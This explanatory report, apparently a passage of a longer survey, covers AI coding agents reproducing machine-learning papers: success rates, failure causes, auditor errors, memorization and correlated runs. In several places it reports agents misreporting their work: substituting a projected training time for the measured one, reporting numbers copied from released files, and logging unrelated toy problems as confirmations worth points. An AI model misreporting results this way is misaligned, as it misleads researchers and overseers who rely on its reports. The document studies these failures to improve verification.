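Salunkhe and colleagues tested both kinds of task by sorting the papers by what their authors had released. Four agents tried each paper once and succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 26–58% |
| Code and data, so the agent trains the model | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 (27%) | 15–44% |
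| No code, so the agent writes it; data are public | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 (15%) | 7–31% |

The first two rows are R4 reproductions and the third is R3. The intervals use Wilson's method, as before. Missing code clearly reduced success, since the four agents together succeeded in only 13 of 132 attempts without it. The effect of missing weights is less certain, because for three of the four agents, the success rates with and without released weights differed by at most nine percentage points.

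A language model read the record of each attempt and assigned a main cause to most of the failures.

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file, such as the wrong set of weights | 38 |
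| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the released files | 9 |
| No cause assigned | 28 |

One of the 38 attempts in the fourth row still counted as a reproduction. The 76 attempts in the first row are the hardest to interpret. Nobody repeated those experiments by hand on the same machines, and each agent had only one attempt per paper, so the cause could be an agent's mistake, an unlucky seed or an error in the paper.

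More computing time would probably not have helped much. The average failed attempt used 29% of its allotted GPU time. On the most compute-intensive papers, which were allotted up to 96 hours each, the agents used only 6% of their time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Successful attempts differed from failed ones mostly in method. The agent ran the authors' main program in 58 of the 73 successful attempts, but in only 160 of the 299 failures with a known cause. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked it against a number in the paper before starting a long run.

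Three people also graded the 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt, without seeing the model's grades. Their grades and the model's agreed on which attempts were reproductions with an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of attempts passed by the model that the people also passed with the share of attempts passed by the people that the model also passed. If the people had also passed 73 attempts, about 60 of them would be the same ones the model passed. The total of 73 is therefore reasonably reliable, but any single grade may be wrong.

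Salunkhe and colleagues ran the four agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The agents were therefore not the strongest available, and their 73 successes are weak evidence of what the best agents could do in 2026. The closest result from a stronger model is the 89% for Opus 5, but its tasks were easier because people had already reproduced every result. For papers without code, neither PaperBench's partial credit nor PaperBenchX's simulations gives a comparable figure. The 15% is probably too low for the best current models, but these tests don't show by how much.

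### The ICML 2026 challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and the research site AlphaXiv invited the public to reproduce ICML papers with coding agents. Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, asks for a public logbook with one page per major claim, and all the scripts, logs and output files. An agent has to attempt a reproduction even if the authors released no code. If it can only run a much smaller experiment or a substitute, it has to label the result "toy" and explain why.

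Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, and that an automated judge graded the logbooks. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but every claim in only 266 (12%). At least one claim was false or in dispute in 23% of the papers. For 242 papers, separate teams reached conflicting results.

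*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit in which the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification before accepting it. Some were wrong, including one that the organizers withdrew because the agent had compared running times in different units. Others held up, including findings of a flawed theorem and of a score distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers.

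Confirmations seem to have received less scrutiny than refutations, so an agent that wrongly confirmed a paper was less likely to be caught than one that wrongly refuted it. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* promises human review for the winning logbooks, while the automated judge assessed the rest.

### Copied numbers and memorized code

An agent usually sees the number it is supposed to reproduce, so a matching number proves little without evidence of where it came from. In ReproBridge, 869 of Gemini's results with the original code fell within the prediction interval, but the main auditing model, OpenAI's Codex, rejected 173 of them. In another case, an agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Both numbers were inside the interval, so the substitution was visible only in the logs.

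Auditing models also make mistakes. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 that should not have counted. Codex had missed 8 of these and Claude 15. With the original code, Codex rejected 43 of Opus 5's matching results, while Claude rejected none. Claude did reject 41 results from Sonnet 4.6, another Claude model, so leniency toward related models may not explain the difference. An investigator can reduce the risk of error by using auditors from two companies and reading the evidence wherever they disagree.

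Hiding the published results from the agent prevents the simplest kind of copying. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, do this for social science. Their system extracts a description of the methods from the paper. The agent that writes the new code sees only that description and the data, not the paper, its results or the original code. A program then compares the new table with the published one cell by cell.

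This does not stop an agent from using what it memorized in training. A model trained on the authors' public code may write much of the same program, including its bugs, when asked to work from the paper. The reproduction would look like R3, but its success would not show that the conclusion is independent of the original code. In RECLAIM, the risk is lowest for papers whose authors released no code. The risk is greater for PaperBench, whose papers date from 2024, and it makes newer models' scores there harder to interpret.

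Investigators can reduce the problem of memorization by choosing papers newer than the model's training data. They can also compare the agent's program with the original, looking for shared oddities that the paper doesn't mention, such as an unusual constant. Memorization matters less when the agent is only rerunning released code, since it is supposed to use that code.

### Several runs are not several teams

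Running an agent five times takes little effort, but five runs of one model are not five independent reproductions. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 runs on four papers. All 12 passed the final check, although they divided the papers into claims differently and matched the numbers with different precision. Runs of one model therefore vary, but they can still share a mistake. If a model tends to misread an ambiguous sentence, most of its runs will misread it the same way.

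Suppose a claim is false and each run has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. If the runs were independent, all five would be wrong 0.03% of the time. Now suppose that for a share $c$ of false claims the model makes the same mistake every time, while for the rest each run errs separately with probability $e$. The chance that all $k$ runs are wrong is

$$c + (1-c)\,e^k$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a misreading shared by all runs makes them wrong with probability $c = 0.15$, and that otherwise each run independently goes wrong through a random slip with probability $e = 0.059$. One run is then wrong 20% of the time, while five runs are all wrong 15% of the time, because repeating a run can remove random slips but not a shared misreading.

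Agents built on different companies' models and instructed by different people should share fewer mistakes, though the models may have learned from much of the same text. The original code and the reproduction may also share mistakes if the original authors wrote their code with the model that later checks it. Independence also means having no conflict of interest. Although an agent has no career to protect, its user or the company that trained it may have a stake in the result. All the runs that one person sets up with one model are best treated as a single reproduction, with a report of how much they vary.

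### Who answers for the assumptions

An agent working from an incomplete paper has to guess, just as a person does. In one ReproBridge task, the paper did not explain how to combine four distances. Claude Sonnet 5 added them and reported 60, but the packaged instructions called for their average, 15. Without a record that the agent had chosen to add the distances, a reader might have blamed the paper for the discrepancy.

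In *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a plan, which a researcher corrects before the agent writes any code. They estimate that the agent reduced the work of reproducing studies in networking, molecular simulation and genomics by a factor of four to six. It was good at installing and debugging software but needed help when the order of the analysis was unclear. The researchers also noticed that data labelled as version 2 of a network protocol had come from a stand-in for version 3, so they did not count those runs as confirming the claims about version 2.

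At the STAI-X 2026 conference, Dong and colleagues also involved the original authors, who listed the command, expected output, tolerance and known limits for each figure or table. An agent then checked 133 of these entries across 36 papers. Human reviewers approved every request before it went to the authors. In the first round, 85 checks did not succeed, but 68 needed no action from the authors, for example because the data were private. Three of the 48 successful checks still needed a correction or explanation.

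The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers and eventually closed them all, although some results were never fully reproduced. The authors' statements made the checks fairer but could also influence them too much. Dong and colleagues cite a test of another system in which rewriting the checklist answers, without changing the paper, led to a more favourable assessment.

An agent cannot take responsibility for a public accusation or vouch for a paper. Anyone who publishes an agent's verdict should first read the assumptions behind it and take responsibility for them.

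### Routine checks or shallow confirmations

Reviewers seldom have time to run a paper's code, so a check that takes little effort could cover many papers that nobody would otherwise examine. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, without running the full experiments. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the papers, and it found 609 discrepancies in them. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% wrong, and 10% either wrong or trivial. Such an audit can find errors that would be repeated in a successful rerun of the code.

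The price depends on how much of the paper the agent checks. RECLAIM's attempts cost $66 for each confirmed reproduction, but each covered one small experiment. In July 2026 the company SAI had agents review all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML. According to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, the median cost of reproducing a whole paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost over $100,000 each. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims confirmed.

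Another Chinese report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same eight successes out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The problems it describes include a paper that claimed its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, when the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Four other papers depended on models that were no longer available.

Cheap agents can also produce large numbers of confirmations that test almost nothing. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena examined a paper about running language models on very long texts, but only gave ten ordinary mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, and never ran the paper's method. The logbook still included an estimate that this would earn two points for "toy-scale" results. In another logbook, JIghomena gave the same model five mathematics problems that were unrelated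 to a claim about how models learn to evade a lie detector, and called the result "directionally consistent" with that claim.

A reader who saw only a count of confirmations might give toy results the same weight as a full experiment. Labeling them "toy" helps, but a conference should also leave them out of its count of reproduced claims. Agents are most useful before submission, when authors can easily fix a missing file or a wrong setting. After publication, a confirmation should count only if somebody specified the claim and tolerance beforehand, the agent ran the paper's actual method, and the reported number can be traced in the logs.
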